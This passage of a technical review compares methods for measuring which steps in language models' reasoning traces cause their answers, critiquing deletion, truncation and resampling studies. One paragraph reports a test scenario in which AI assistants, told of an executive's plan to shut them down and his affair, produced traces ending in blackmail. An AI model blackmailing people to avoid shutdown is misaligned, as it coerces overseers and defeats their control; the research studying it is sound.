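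*Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases* (2016) introduced the causal effect to databases for this reason. In its example, the query is whether any path connects two points, and three separate paths do, with one, two and three links. Every link has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) gives the links' causal effects. The table adds their Shapley values and treats each link as a step in a trace.

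| Route | Responsibility of each step | Banzhaf value of each step | Shapley value of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1/3 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Two steps | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Three steps | 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Single-step deletion gives 0 for all six steps. The averages are higher for the one-step route because its step is enough on its own, whereas a step in a longer route matters only when the other steps in that route are present.

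*SkillShapley* (2026) applied Shapley values to blocks of the written instructions that AI agents follow. On all three tasks where it could compute exact values, deleting the blocks with the highest Shapley values first hurt performance faster than deleting blocks in the order ranked by simpler methods. This test somewhat favours Shapley values because it removes several blocks together, but that is also when single deletion is least reliable.

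Averaging can also miss a step that matters. Azúa and Bertossi report that the Banzhaf value is positive for exactly the actual causes when adding items never does harm. With readers for which an added item can do harm, gains and losses can cancel. In the trace that makes a mistake at u3 and then corrects it, adding u3 makes the answer wrong when only u1 and u2 are present, but makes it right when u4 is also present. The Banzhaf value of u3 is therefore 0, although deleting u3 alone changes the answer. Its Shapley value is 1/6, because the two cases have different weights.

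Scores computed from *v* also cannot distinguish an active route from an unused backup. The early, late and combining readers have the same *v*, so s3 gets a Shapley value of 1/4 even if the reader never used it.

### The redundancy bound

Basu and Chakraborty's argument against redundancy starts from the *necessity rate*, the share of single deletions that change the answer. With *k* independent routes, they argue, this rate is at most 1/*k*, so

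*k* ≤ 1/necessity.

GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% on film reviews implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000 as the paper claims. The traces averaged about seven steps, and separate routes need at least one step each, so counting the steps gives a much tighter upper limit of about seven routes on average.

For a deterministic reader that uses any complete route, the necessity rate is 0 whether a trace has two separate routes, as in the 17 × 24 trace, or more. The inequality is true in all these cases, but it gives no information about the number of routes beyond the first. For this reader, a single necessary step proves that the trace doesn't contain two separate routes.

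The mistake in the argument is equating the share of disrupted routes with the chance that the answer changes. The two would be equal if the reader picked one of the *k* routes uniformly at random and failed whenever that route was broken. If every step also belonged to exactly one route, each deletion would change the answer with probability 1/*k*, and a necessity rate of 0.1% would indicate 1,000 routes. But if half the steps are irrelevant and belong to no route, the rate halves and the estimated number of routes doubles.

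More importantly, such a reader never falls back on a second route when the first fails. When each route is a single step, the reader's single-deletion effects add up to exactly *W*. The assumption that would make the bound hold therefore excludes the kind of redundancy Basu and Chakraborty want to test for.

Their other test, which shows the model one step at a time, gives them a better argument. On film reviews, 98% of GPT-5.4's steps were enough on their own, and they conclude that the model was reacting to individual cues rather than combining observations. This is evidence against long alternative routes but not against copies, since each copy is also enough on its own. The prompts in both tests also include the review itself, so the model may have needed no steps at all. If it answers equally well without the trace, *W* is close to zero and there is almost no effect to divide among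 the steps. Comparing answers with and without the trace tests this without an estimate of the number of routes.

### What positive and null results establish

If deleting a step changes the answer, and the change isn't sampling noise, the answer depended on that step while all the others were present. The step is then a cause under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. But the size of the effect doesn't measure the step's share of the result, because in a chain of ten necessary steps, deleting any one removes the whole result. Deletion can exaggerate harm in a similar way. Liu found that removing planning from the full agent raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points, from 24% to 42%, but planning's Shapley value was only about −6 points.

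With diminishing returns, the single-deletion effect *d*(*i*) is the smallest gain that step *i* makes in any combination, and the step's solo effect is the largest. The Shapley and Banzhaf values lie between these two effects, so 2*n* deletions, plus one run each with the full and the empty trace, are enough to bound both values. Without diminishing returns, the bounds can fail. In the 17 × 24 trace, for example, s1 has single-deletion and solo effects of 0 but a Shapley value of 1/4.

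If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, that shows only that the other steps were enough to reach it. Zhai and colleagues carefully define a critical step as one whose removal alone flips the answer.

A null result from a single-step intervention doesn't prove that the step is redundant with others. Nikankin and colleagues explain their null results by saying that the model can recover the answer from other steps. That is plausible on problems the model usually fails without its trace, but any particular step might still be padding.

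Finding that no single deletion changes the answer is more informative when the effect of deleting the whole trace is also known. Suppose a reader always gives the same answer to the same text, and no single deletion changes that answer, but deleting the whole trace does. Then the smallest set of steps whose deletion changes the answer has at least two members, and deleting only some of them changes nothing, so it is a redundancy set. This proof holds whether or not the reader is monotone, but it doesn't identify the members of the set.

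When a reader's answers vary, the corresponding sign is that *W* exceeds the sum of the single-deletion effects. Some step must then contribute more with fewer other steps present than it does when added last, since otherwise the gains in the telescoping sum could not reach *W*. Checking this takes only *n* + 2 measurements, but they have to be precise. In a trace of 144 steps, single effects averaging 0.007 would add up to a whole effect of about 1, and five forced answers per deletion would almost never detect an effect that small. Long lists of apparent nulls can therefore come from many small contributions as well as from redundancy. Even if the sum equals or exceeds *W*, the trace may contain redundant steps, as it does when "17 × 4 = 68" appears twice.

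## What deletion experiments on real traces have found

If deleting single steps leaves the answer unchanged, that shows joint dependence only if deleting more steps changes it. Four studies from 2026 deleted steps from real traces, both one at a time and many at once. Only Nikankin and colleagues first checked for each problem that the model needed its trace.

### How often one deletion changes the answer

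Zhai and colleagues deleted single steps from four reasoning models' traces on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They called a step critical if deleting it changed the answer.

| Model | Critical steps, MATH-500 | Critical steps, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 of 743 (8.3%) | 0 of 698 |
| QwQ-32B | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) | 38 of 1,240 (3.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) | 11 of 248 (4.4%) |
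| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) | 76 of 856 (8.9%) |
| All four | 80 of 8,507 (0.9%) | 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) |

The totals combine models with very different rates of critical steps. R1 supplied 9% of the MATH-500 steps but 62 of the 80 critical ones. Without R1, the rate on MATH-500 is 0.2%.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower rate on the harder benchmark to length, since one step is a smaller part of a longer trace. Length explains only part of the drop. QwQ's traces were about twice as long on MATH-500 as on GSM8K, which would halve the rate if the number of critical steps per trace stayed the same. Instead, the rate fell by a factor of more than 20, although this factor is imprecise because there were only three critical steps. QwQ's longer traces probably contain fewer critical steps, perhaps because they have more alternative routes or restate the result more often. R1's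 rate rose, from 0% on GSM8K to 8.3% on MATH-500.

It isn't clear which model gave the answers in this test. According to one appendix, the model that wrote the trace was forced to answer, and its prompt began with a note that one step had been removed. Another appendix attributes the answers to a "judge". If the answering model saw the note, it may have filled in the missing step, which would make steps seem more dispensable than they are.

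Basu and Chakraborty tested more models and got very different results. They asked each model to think step by step, then split its response into sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose deletion changed the answer (necessity) and the percentage that recovered the answer alone (sufficiency). A dash means they report no result.

| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
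|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 88.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.0 | 98.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.2 | 96.9 | – | – |
| Grok-4 non-reasoning | 7.2 | 89.7 | 6.5 | 40.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
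| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 68.0 | 88.7 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5 | 17.8 | 82.3 | – | – |

On GSM8K, Grok-4 without its reasoning mode comes closest to the pattern of alternative routes, in which each step is neither necessary nor sufficient alone. The percentages of its sentences that were necessary and that were sufficient add up to less than 47, so at least 53% were neither. However, irrelevant sentences would produce the same result in these tests.

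Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter, because o4-mini and the two R1 models have high necessity on mathematics. But those two R1 models are distilled, which means they learned by imitating R1's output. R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning, yet Zhai and colleagues found no critical step among the 698 they deleted from its GSM8K traces.

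### Can the o4-mini figures be right?

At face value, o4-mini's GSM8K traces are almost plain chains. Deleting one sentence changed the answer 87.5% of the time, and a single sentence recovered it only 1.7% of the time. The figures for film reviews are nearly the same, but they are hard to believe. The single-sentence prompt also repeats the review and asks for its sentiment. It doesn't name the two possible answers, but a model that ignored the sentence and guessed "positive" or "negative" would match its original answer about half the time, whereas o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Reordering the sentences without removing any changed the answer 91% of the time.

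Most likely, many of these tests produced no answer that the scoring program could recognise, and the program counted a missing answer as a changed one. Basu and Chakraborty report a similar error on a news-classification task, where their program at first misread Claude Opus's long responses. Correcting it lowered Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Misreading answers can therefore make every step in a trace look necessary. Until someone rules out such an error for o4-mini, its 88% is weak evidence that its traces lack redundancy.

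### Kimi-K2.5 and "scaffolding"

Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K is the most striking case in the other direction. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 94 points, but only 1.4% of deletions changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty sort each model-task pair by two cut-offs. They call the reasoning genuine if it adds more than 20 points of accuracy and more than 20% of deletions change the answer, scaffolding if it adds that much accuracy but fewer deletions change the answer, and decorative if neither figure exceeds 20. Seven pairs were genuine, six were scaffolding and nine were decorative. The scaffolding group includes Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same task, where reasoning added 55 points and 4% of deletions changed the answer.

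If Kimi's figures are right, the redundancy that Basu and Chakraborty concede but dismiss must be very common in its traces. The traces average about 0.08 critical steps each, so at most about 8% contain one, but reasoning made the difference on about 94% of problems. In roughly 85% of traces, then, no single step would be critical, but removing the whole trace would lose the answer. Each of those traces must contain a redundancy set.

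Those sets would also be large. About 91% of Kimi's sentences recovered the answer alone, or five of the five or six in an average trace. For a monotone reader, a deletion can break the answer only if it removes all of those sentences, so deleting two or three would look as harmless as deleting one.

Kimi's 2% accuracy on GSM8K without reasoning needs checking. On film reviews, its accuracy without reasoning was 3%. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts, including one with a separate instruction to reply with exactly one word, and got 0% each time on both tasks. They conclude that the answer format was not the problem and that Kimi can't answer without reasoning. But a model that guessed whether each review was positive should still be right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that Kimi gave no usable answer, and the same fault could have lowered its GSM8K score.

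The deletion tests also replace the direct question with a prompt for an answer "based on this reasoning", which still allows a model to work the problem out again. Giving Kimi this prompt with every sentence of the reasoning removed would largely settle whether it needs the trace. If Kimi still answered correctly, there would be no joint dependence to explain, but if it failed, the case for redundancy among the sentences would be strong.

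### Removing the end or the beginning of a trace

Zhai and colleagues did not include an empty trace in their truncation test either. They collected three traces from each model for each of 210 problems and kept the 1,880 that reached the right answer. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the shortest opening from which the model gave the right answer when forced to answer, depending on the model and benchmark. Even on the hardest level of MATH-500, the averages ranged from 46% to 85%.

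In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median trace needed only its first step. That step often restates the problem, so many of these models may have needed no steps. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same openings and told to rely only on the reasoning supplied, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%. Qwen3's apparent success with short openings may have come partly from its own ability to solve the problems.

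The measure also stops at the first correct forced answer. If the forced answer is right after step 3, wrong after step 4 and right again after step 20, the measure counts everything after step 3 as redundant. A long trace gives the model many chances to get the right answer early by luck.

Truncation can also make a trace look more efficient than it is. In one 45-step trace about converting number bases, R1 gave the right answer only from the full trace. Zhai and colleagues say that every step contributed, but the test shows only that the 45th step is critical, because the first 44 fail without it. Any of those 44 might still be dispensable.

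Another of their tests kept only the beginning, the end, the middle or a random selection of each trace. It used 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model, and a judge supplied the answers. For QwQ, the last 5% of the steps was always enough. For R1, the ending was enough at least 96% of the time at every length tested. The beginning did much worse and had to include half the trace to be enough 75–85% of the time.

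If the last half of a QwQ trace is always enough and the first half is enough about three-quarters of the time, then about three-quarters of the traces contain two sufficient sets with no step in common. With a monotone reader, no single deletion can break such a trace. This is consistent with the finding that three of QwQ's 2,604 steps were critical. However, the sufficient set in the last half may contain little reasoning, because the end of a trace usually states the answer.

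### Deleting one step after another

Removing a fixed stretch can't find a sufficient set scattered through a trace. Chowdhury and Manocha instead search for the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer, which they call the *minimal core*. This is stricter than a minimal sufficient set. If a trace has one route of two steps and another of three, both routes are minimal sufficient sets, but only the shorter is a minimal core.

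Finding the minimal core for certain means testing every subset, so they use *greedy backward elimination*:

1. Start with the full trace.
2. Try deleting each remaining step, one at a time.
3. Among the deletions that preserve the answer, make the one that does the least estimated harm, such as the smallest loss of probability for the original answer.
4. Repeat with the shortened trace until every further deletion changes the answer.

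The search takes at most 55 tests for a ten-step trace, while testing every subset would take 1,024. Across four models and six benchmarks, the traces averaged 9.9 steps, and the search removed 46% of the steps. It removed 58% on easy problems and 34% on hard ones.

Chowdhury and Manocha compared this search with two simpler methods. One deletes steps at random. The other scores every step once by single deletion, then removes the lowest-scoring steps without rescoring. The table shows how often the original answer survived when each method aimed to remove half the steps. GPQA-Diamond contains expert-level science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require several facts. The last column gives the share of steps the greedy search had removed when it stopped on its own.

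| Benchmark | Random | Scored once | Greedy | Removed by greedy at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59% | 80% | 88% | 56% |
| StrategyQA | 55% | 77% | 84% | 55% |
| MATH-500 | 38% | 63% | 74% | 47% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35% | 58% | 68% | 42% |
| Average | 47% | 70% | 79% | 50% |

Scoring the steps once beats random deletion by 23 points, so single-deletion scores are informative, at least when they measure changes in probability and not just changed answers. Rescoring after each deletion adds another 9 points. This suggests that the steps interact, because if each step had the same effect whatever else was missing, rescoring would not change the ranking and both methods would delete the same steps.

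For example, all four steps in the 17 × 24 trace have a single-deletion score of zero, so a method that scores them only once has no basis for choosing which two to delete. If it chooses at random, it preserves the answer a third of the time, because only two of the six pairs are safe to delete. If the greedy search deletes s1 first, it then finds that s3 and s4 have become necessary, so it deletes s2.

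Early stopping seems to explain part of the greedy search's 9-point advantage. The search stops when no deletion is safe, and Chowdhury and Manocha then use the set it has reached, even if it has removed less than half the trace. The simpler methods must remove half. The greedy search's advantage was 10 points on GPQA-Diamond and 11 on MATH-500, where it usually stopped before halfway, compared with 8 on GSM8K and 7 on StrategyQA, where it usually got past halfway. The advantage that remains on these two easier benchmarks suggests that early stopping doesn't explain the whole gap, though the search will have stopped early on some traces there too.

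### Why isn't retention 100%?

The final cores preserved the original answer in only 86% of cases on average. This is puzzling because the search never makes a deletion that changes the answer, so every core should preserve it. Chowdhury and Manocha prove that the resulting core is sufficient, but they don't explain the other 14% of cases.

About one core in seven was not sufficient when scored, and on hard problems it was nearly one in three, so the 46% overstates how much of a trace the search can safely remove. Random variation could explain these failures. A shortened trace that gives the original answer 80% of the time will usually pass a single check, but has a one in five chance of failing when it is scored again. A search that tries dozens of deletions and keeps those that pass will keep some that passed by luck. Alternatively, the search and the final scoring may have used different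 prompts or different ways of reading the answer.

The published examples suggest the opposite error as well. In one, the question is whether a person needs a passport to fly from New York to Paris, and the core keeps three of six steps. According to the algorithm, dropping any of the three should change the answer. But any of the four models should be able to answer this question without a reasoning trace, so the search should have removed every step.

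In another example, the problem is to find *a*² + *b*² when *a* + *b* = 10 and *ab* = 21. The model first uses an algebraic identity to get 58, then solves for the two numbers, 3 and 7, and adds their squares. Chowdhury and Manocha treat the second calculation as a check that can be removed. But it also reaches the answer on its own, so a search that started by deleting the identity might have kept the second calculation instead.

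Their results also conflict with those of Basu and Chakraborty on a model that both studies tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On GSM8K, the greedy search shortened its traces from 9.2 steps to 4.0, and the answer stayed the same 94% of the time. In the other study, 91% of single deletions changed the answer. At that rate, a nine-step trace would have, on average, less than one step that the search could delete first. The two studies used different prompts and divided the traces differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Zhai and colleagues found that 4.4% of steps were critical for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, which is much closer to the greedy result.

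### Core subsequences

Nikankin and colleagues first intervened on single steps in four ways: deleting the step, replacing it with filler such as "Let me think...", paraphrasing it, and replacing the model's activations over the step with averages from unrelated traces. In the great majority of cases, none of these meaningfully affected whether the model answered correctly, though the paper gives no exact rate. The interventions did change the activations at later steps, and deletion and filler usually changed them more than paraphrase did.

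So they studied whole subsequences, using five models on MATH-500 and HARP, a larger set of competition problems. After removing answer-giving steps, they searched in two stages for a *core reasoning subsequence* within each trace's shortest sufficient opening.

The first stage estimates how strongly each step influences every later one, using gradients, which measure how much a small change to the earlier step's input would alter the probability of the later step's words. The method then works backwards from the last step, collecting the most influential earlier steps and lowering the influence threshold until the collected steps are enough for the right answer. The second stage tries to drop each remaining step, starting with the least influential, and retries the ones it could not drop until a full round removes nothing.

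The remaining text must also be reasonably probable for the model, so the core could include some steps that aren't needed for the answer. This is probably rare, because core sizes on MATH-500 hardly changed when the required probability score ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

The cores contained 18–31% of the opening, depending on the model and benchmark. When the method skipped the first stage and tried deletions in random order, the cores contained 22–33%. They were larger, at 31–43%, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose and ranked the steps from their text. The influence scores gave smaller cores than random order in nine of ten comparisons, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. Retesting after each deletion seems to matter more than the order of deletions.

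On HARP, multiplying the averages gives a core of roughly 12 to 15 steps, from full traces that averaged between 96 and 191 steps. These figures cover a selected group of traces, since many had already dropped out when their answer-giving steps were removed.

### Evidence of joint dependence

The core sizes also indicate that many openings contain more than one minimal sufficient set. If an opening had only one, every order of deletion would end at that set for a monotone reader, and all three methods would produce cores of the same size. The sizes differed, even though cutting each trace to its shortest sufficient opening had already removed most later alternatives. Some of the difference could be sampling noise, because each test used only five answers.

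Together, the cores and the null results for single steps make a stronger argument for redundancy sets. Dropping any step from a core makes the model fail, except for the rare steps kept for naturalness and the last step, which the method always keeps. Most of the dozen or so core steps are therefore relevant to the answer, but almost none is critical alone in the full trace. For a monotone reader, a relevant step that isn't critical must belong to a redundancy set. Real models aren't monotone, so this may not hold for every step, but if no single deletion breaks one of these traces, that trace must still contain a redundancy set.

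In a preliminary stage of the same study, Nikankin and colleagues tested joint deletion more directly. They call a step a shortcut if it states the answer or is enough to produce it alone. They removed all the shortcuts from a trace at once and counted how many correct traces were still sufficient.

| Model | HARP: correct traces | HARP: still sufficient | MATH-500: correct traces | MATH-500: still sufficient |
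|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3,578 | 2,430 (68%) | 330 | 235 (71%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2,169 | 726 (33%) | 262 | 114 (44%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,808 | 938 (33%) | 279 | 130 (47%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3,014 | 1,022 (34%) | 291 | 121 (42%) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 2,539 | 1,087 (43%) | 299 | 156 (52%) |

After the shortcuts were deleted, 55% of 15,569 correct traces were no longer sufficient. Deleting one step from the same kinds of traces almost never mattered, so most of these failures must come from losing several shortcuts together. This is the clearest evidence of joint dependence in the four studies, but the dependence is of a fairly uninteresting kind. A trace that states its answer five times will remain sufficient after losing any one statement, and the model may fail without all five simply because it had been copying them. The 45% of traces that remained sufficient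 show that the other steps could often support the answer too.

Joint necessity therefore seems to be common in traces that a model needs, but these studies don't show how much of it comes from repeated conclusions and how much from separate lines of reasoning. Separating the two requires knowing which steps form each redundancy set, and none of the four studies tests every pair of steps in a trace, let alone every larger set.

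For short traces, an exhaustive test would be cheap. Basu and Chakraborty ran 15 tests on a typical six-step response, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. Testing all 64 subsets of the steps would cost about four times as much and would identify every redundancy set in the response. A 100-step trace has 4,950 pairs of steps. Testing each pair with five forced answers would take almost 25,000 answers and would still miss every redundancy set of three or more steps.

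## Tests that change the surrounding steps

Several methods fall between deleting one step at a time and testing every combination of steps. They measure a step's effect after altering earlier steps, letting the model rewrite later steps, or removing a chosen group of other steps. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, each method tests a step under a few contingencies, and the choice of contingencies determines what the method misses.

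### The True-Thinking Score

In a post about the first version of their work, from October 2025, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute. A step has an AND role if the answer requires both that step and the earlier ones. It has an OR role if either the step or the earlier steps are enough, as when a check confirms a result the trace has already reached. Corrupting an OR step alone doesn't change the answer, so a test of necessity wrongly classifies the step as unused.

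The True-Thinking Score is meant to detect both roles. Zhao and colleagues show the model the steps up to and including the one under test and force an answer, then repeat this with that step corrupted, or deleted if it contains no numbers. They make this comparison once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered. The score is the average size of the two resulting changes in the probability of the model's original answer.

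With deletion in place of corruption throughout, the 17 × 24 trace gets these scores:

| Step | Effect with earlier steps intact | Effect with earlier steps deleted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score detects an alternative route of one step but not one of several steps. If the trace continued after s2 with "340 + 68 = 408", that step would score 0.5, because it gives the answer even when all earlier steps are deleted. But deleting everything before s4 removes both the first route and s3, which s4 needs. Measuring s4's effect without the first route would require deleting s1 or s2 and keeping s3. The 60th step of a trace has 2⁵⁹ possible sets of earlier steps, and the score uses two of them.

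Step s1 scores 0 for a different reason, which is that the reader can't answer immediately after it. It would still score 0 if the trace ended after s2, even though both steps would then be necessary. In a chain of ten necessary steps, only the tenth would score above zero. A real model can do some of the remaining work without writing it, so its early steps may score a little higher. This effect may still partly explain why Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher.

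On the MATH competition problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. On AIME problems, steps from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged about 0.03, with 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. A step with a purely AND or purely OR role can't score above 0.5, so the steps above 0.7 all have a large effect in both comparisons.

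Some of the low scores are hard to interpret because a step may be useful only in combination with another. In one trace, the model has already found the area of a quadrilateral, then recalculates it from two triangles with areas of 1.5 and 4.5. Neither area gives the answer by itself, so both calculations could score near zero even if the model was able to use them together. The sentence that adds them to get 6 also scored low, which is better evidence that the model ignored the recalculation, because that sentence states the result.

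Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss some causal pathways. To support it, they deleted many steps together. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH mostly preserved accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The ranking is therefore useful, but any step that states the answer should score high and stay in the shortened trace, where the model can copy it. The 17 × 24 trace contains no such step. Three of its steps tie for the lowest score, so pruning half the trace by score does no better than deleting two steps at random.

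They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of these shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. The paper reports a 66% reduction in length, but its token counts fell from 732 to 488, a reduction of a third.

There is some evidence that the second half of the score adds information. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then shifted other steps' activations along that direction to make the model use those steps more, or against it to make the model use them less. In two such tests on MATH, the answer changed 38% and 62.5% of the time, compared with 10% and 41.6% when they chose the steps by the necessity half alone. However, their usual cut-off for a high-scoring step was 0.9, which excludes steps with only an OR role, so the result is weak evidence about redundant steps in particular.

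A related test by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to the case of two routes. It used traces that contained a correct self-check, but in which the model still followed corrupted earlier steps to a wrong answer. Pushing the activations over the whole check along the same direction recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases at the most effective layer. The written check was therefore usable as a backup in many of these traces, although the model had not used it.

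### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A trace's *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that supplying the trace would turn a wrong answer into a right one. A step's *probability of necessity* is the chance that a right answer would become wrong if an altered step took its place and the model rewrote everything after it. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, or PNS, is the chance that both halves of the comparison come out as expected:

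PNS = *P*(right with the original trace, and wrong with the rewritten one).

If the original trace always gives the right answer, the first half is certain, and

PNS = 1 − *P*(right with the rewritten trace).

Yu and colleagues' method uses only traces that give the right answer, so the whole trace must be sufficient, and each step's score measures necessity. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism, saying the measure corresponds to the half of their score that keeps the earlier steps intact. The match isn't exact, because Yu and colleagues let the model write new steps before it answers.

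The algorithm goes through the trace in order. For each step, one model writes an alternative and several continuations, and another judges the results. The algorithm keeps the step if enough continuations fail and drops it otherwise. The new text must also differ in meaning from the original step and from everything that followed it in the original trace.

That last requirement makes the test a joint deletion. When the algorithm tests s1 in the 17 × 24 trace, it also forbids the model to write s2, s3 or s4. If the model can't do the multiplication a third way, it fails, and s1 scores 1. s2 also scores 1, because s1 can't produce the answer without it. But s3 and s4 score 0, because the first route is already complete. The algorithm keeps s1 and s2, which form a minimal sufficient set, and drops the second route because it comes later in the trace.

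Because the same rule strictly bans the original content, even an irrelevant step can score 1. If the trace opened with "Let me do this carefully", testing that sentence would rule out all four calculations, and the model would fail without them. By contrast, a capable model can make steps look unimportant. If it can find a third route, such as 10 × 24 plus 7 × 24, every step scores 0 and the algorithm drops the whole trace.

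The algorithm removed many steps. The table shows the results for traces by Qwen-2.5-72B and traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. Qwen-2.5-72B wrote the replacements for both. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Qwen's traces: steps | Qwen's traces: accuracy | QwQ's traces: steps | QwQ's traces: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% | 23.9 → 3.0 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
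| CommonsenseQA | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% | 17.8 → 7.4 | 83.2% → 88.0% |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% | 50.3 → 11.0 | 87.6% → 94.3% |

On AIME, Qwen's traces shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. This is consistent with the algorithm dropping steps a model can easily replace, since Qwen solved only about a sixth of those problems to begin with. The accuracy gains call for some caution because the algorithm takes the correct answer as an input. In QwQ's case, the algorithm may also have dropped steps that QwQ needed but Qwen did not.

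Yu and colleagues describe the remaining steps as both sufficient and necessary, but their published algorithm doesn't guarantee this. It can drop a step because a new continuation reached the answer without that step, but the final trace doesn't include that continuation.

### When the model writes the step again

A step can be dispensable because the model can rewrite or replace it, even when the text has no redundancy. The trace that stops after s2 has only one route, and deleting s1 from the finished text makes a forced answer fail. But if the model resumes writing from where s1 stood, it may write s1 again or start from 17 × 25. It then reaches 408, and s1 appears to have had no effect.

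Bogdan and colleagues compare two measures of a sentence's importance. Calculation sentences changed the answers most when the model was forced to answer after each sentence, but planning and backtracking sentences mattered more when the rest of the trace was resampled. Much of this difference arises because a model that has decided on a method can usually redo a missing calculation, whereas a different plan may change the rest of its reasoning.

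In one of the paper's problems, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, because each of the five digits converts to four binary digits, but this overlooks a leading zero. Its 13th sentence is a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer there doesn't show the rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

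If the model can reliably multiply 17 × 24, resampling would find almost no effect for any step in the full trace. Bogdan and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing questions that the model answers correctly 25–75% of the time. They also exclude sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations agree on the answer, which would probably remove s3 and s4, along with many later checks in real traces. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't yet fully handle overdetermination or independent sufficient causes.

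Choosing a different sentence at one position doesn't stop its content from returning later. To measure this resilience, Macar and colleagues intervene repeatedly and count how often the content returns:

1. Resample the trace from the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the two are similar enough, resample again from that sentence.
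4. Stop when the content no longer returns, or after a set number of attempts.

They then compare the original answers with those from continuations in which the content never reappears, a measure they call *counterfactual++ importance*.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads that an executive will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Four models each produced 20 traces that ended in blackmail. With ordinary resampling, every category of sentence seemed about equally important. When the researchers kept the removed content from returning, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect and were the easiest to eliminate. The models' rewriting of removed content had apparently hidden the difference in importance between the two categories.

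Repeated removal works like deleting all later copies of a sentence together, including copies the model has yet to write. It leaves any copy that came before the target, so it should start from the first occurrence. More importantly, it doesn't block alternative routes. If the model can't write "17 × 20 = 340" in any form, it can still start from 17 × 25, and s1 again appears to have no effect. Blocking the second route would require knowing about it beforehand.

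Resampling also takes a lot of compute, which Macar and colleagues call the main limitation of their approach. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 144-sentence trace needs 14,400 continuations. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged about 4,200 tokens. If continuations average half that length, resampling one trace takes about 30 million tokens, not counting any repeated removal.

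### A linear model of the trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid most of this cost by writing no new text. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question, the reasoning and the final answer into units. It then fits a structural equation for each unit the model wrote:

log-probability of the unit = constant + the sum of the contributions of the earlier units that are present.

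To estimate the contributions, the method deletes each unit once and runs the network over the remaining text. Each run gives the log-probabilities of all the later units, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. The result is a table of how much each unit contributes to every later one, including the final answer.

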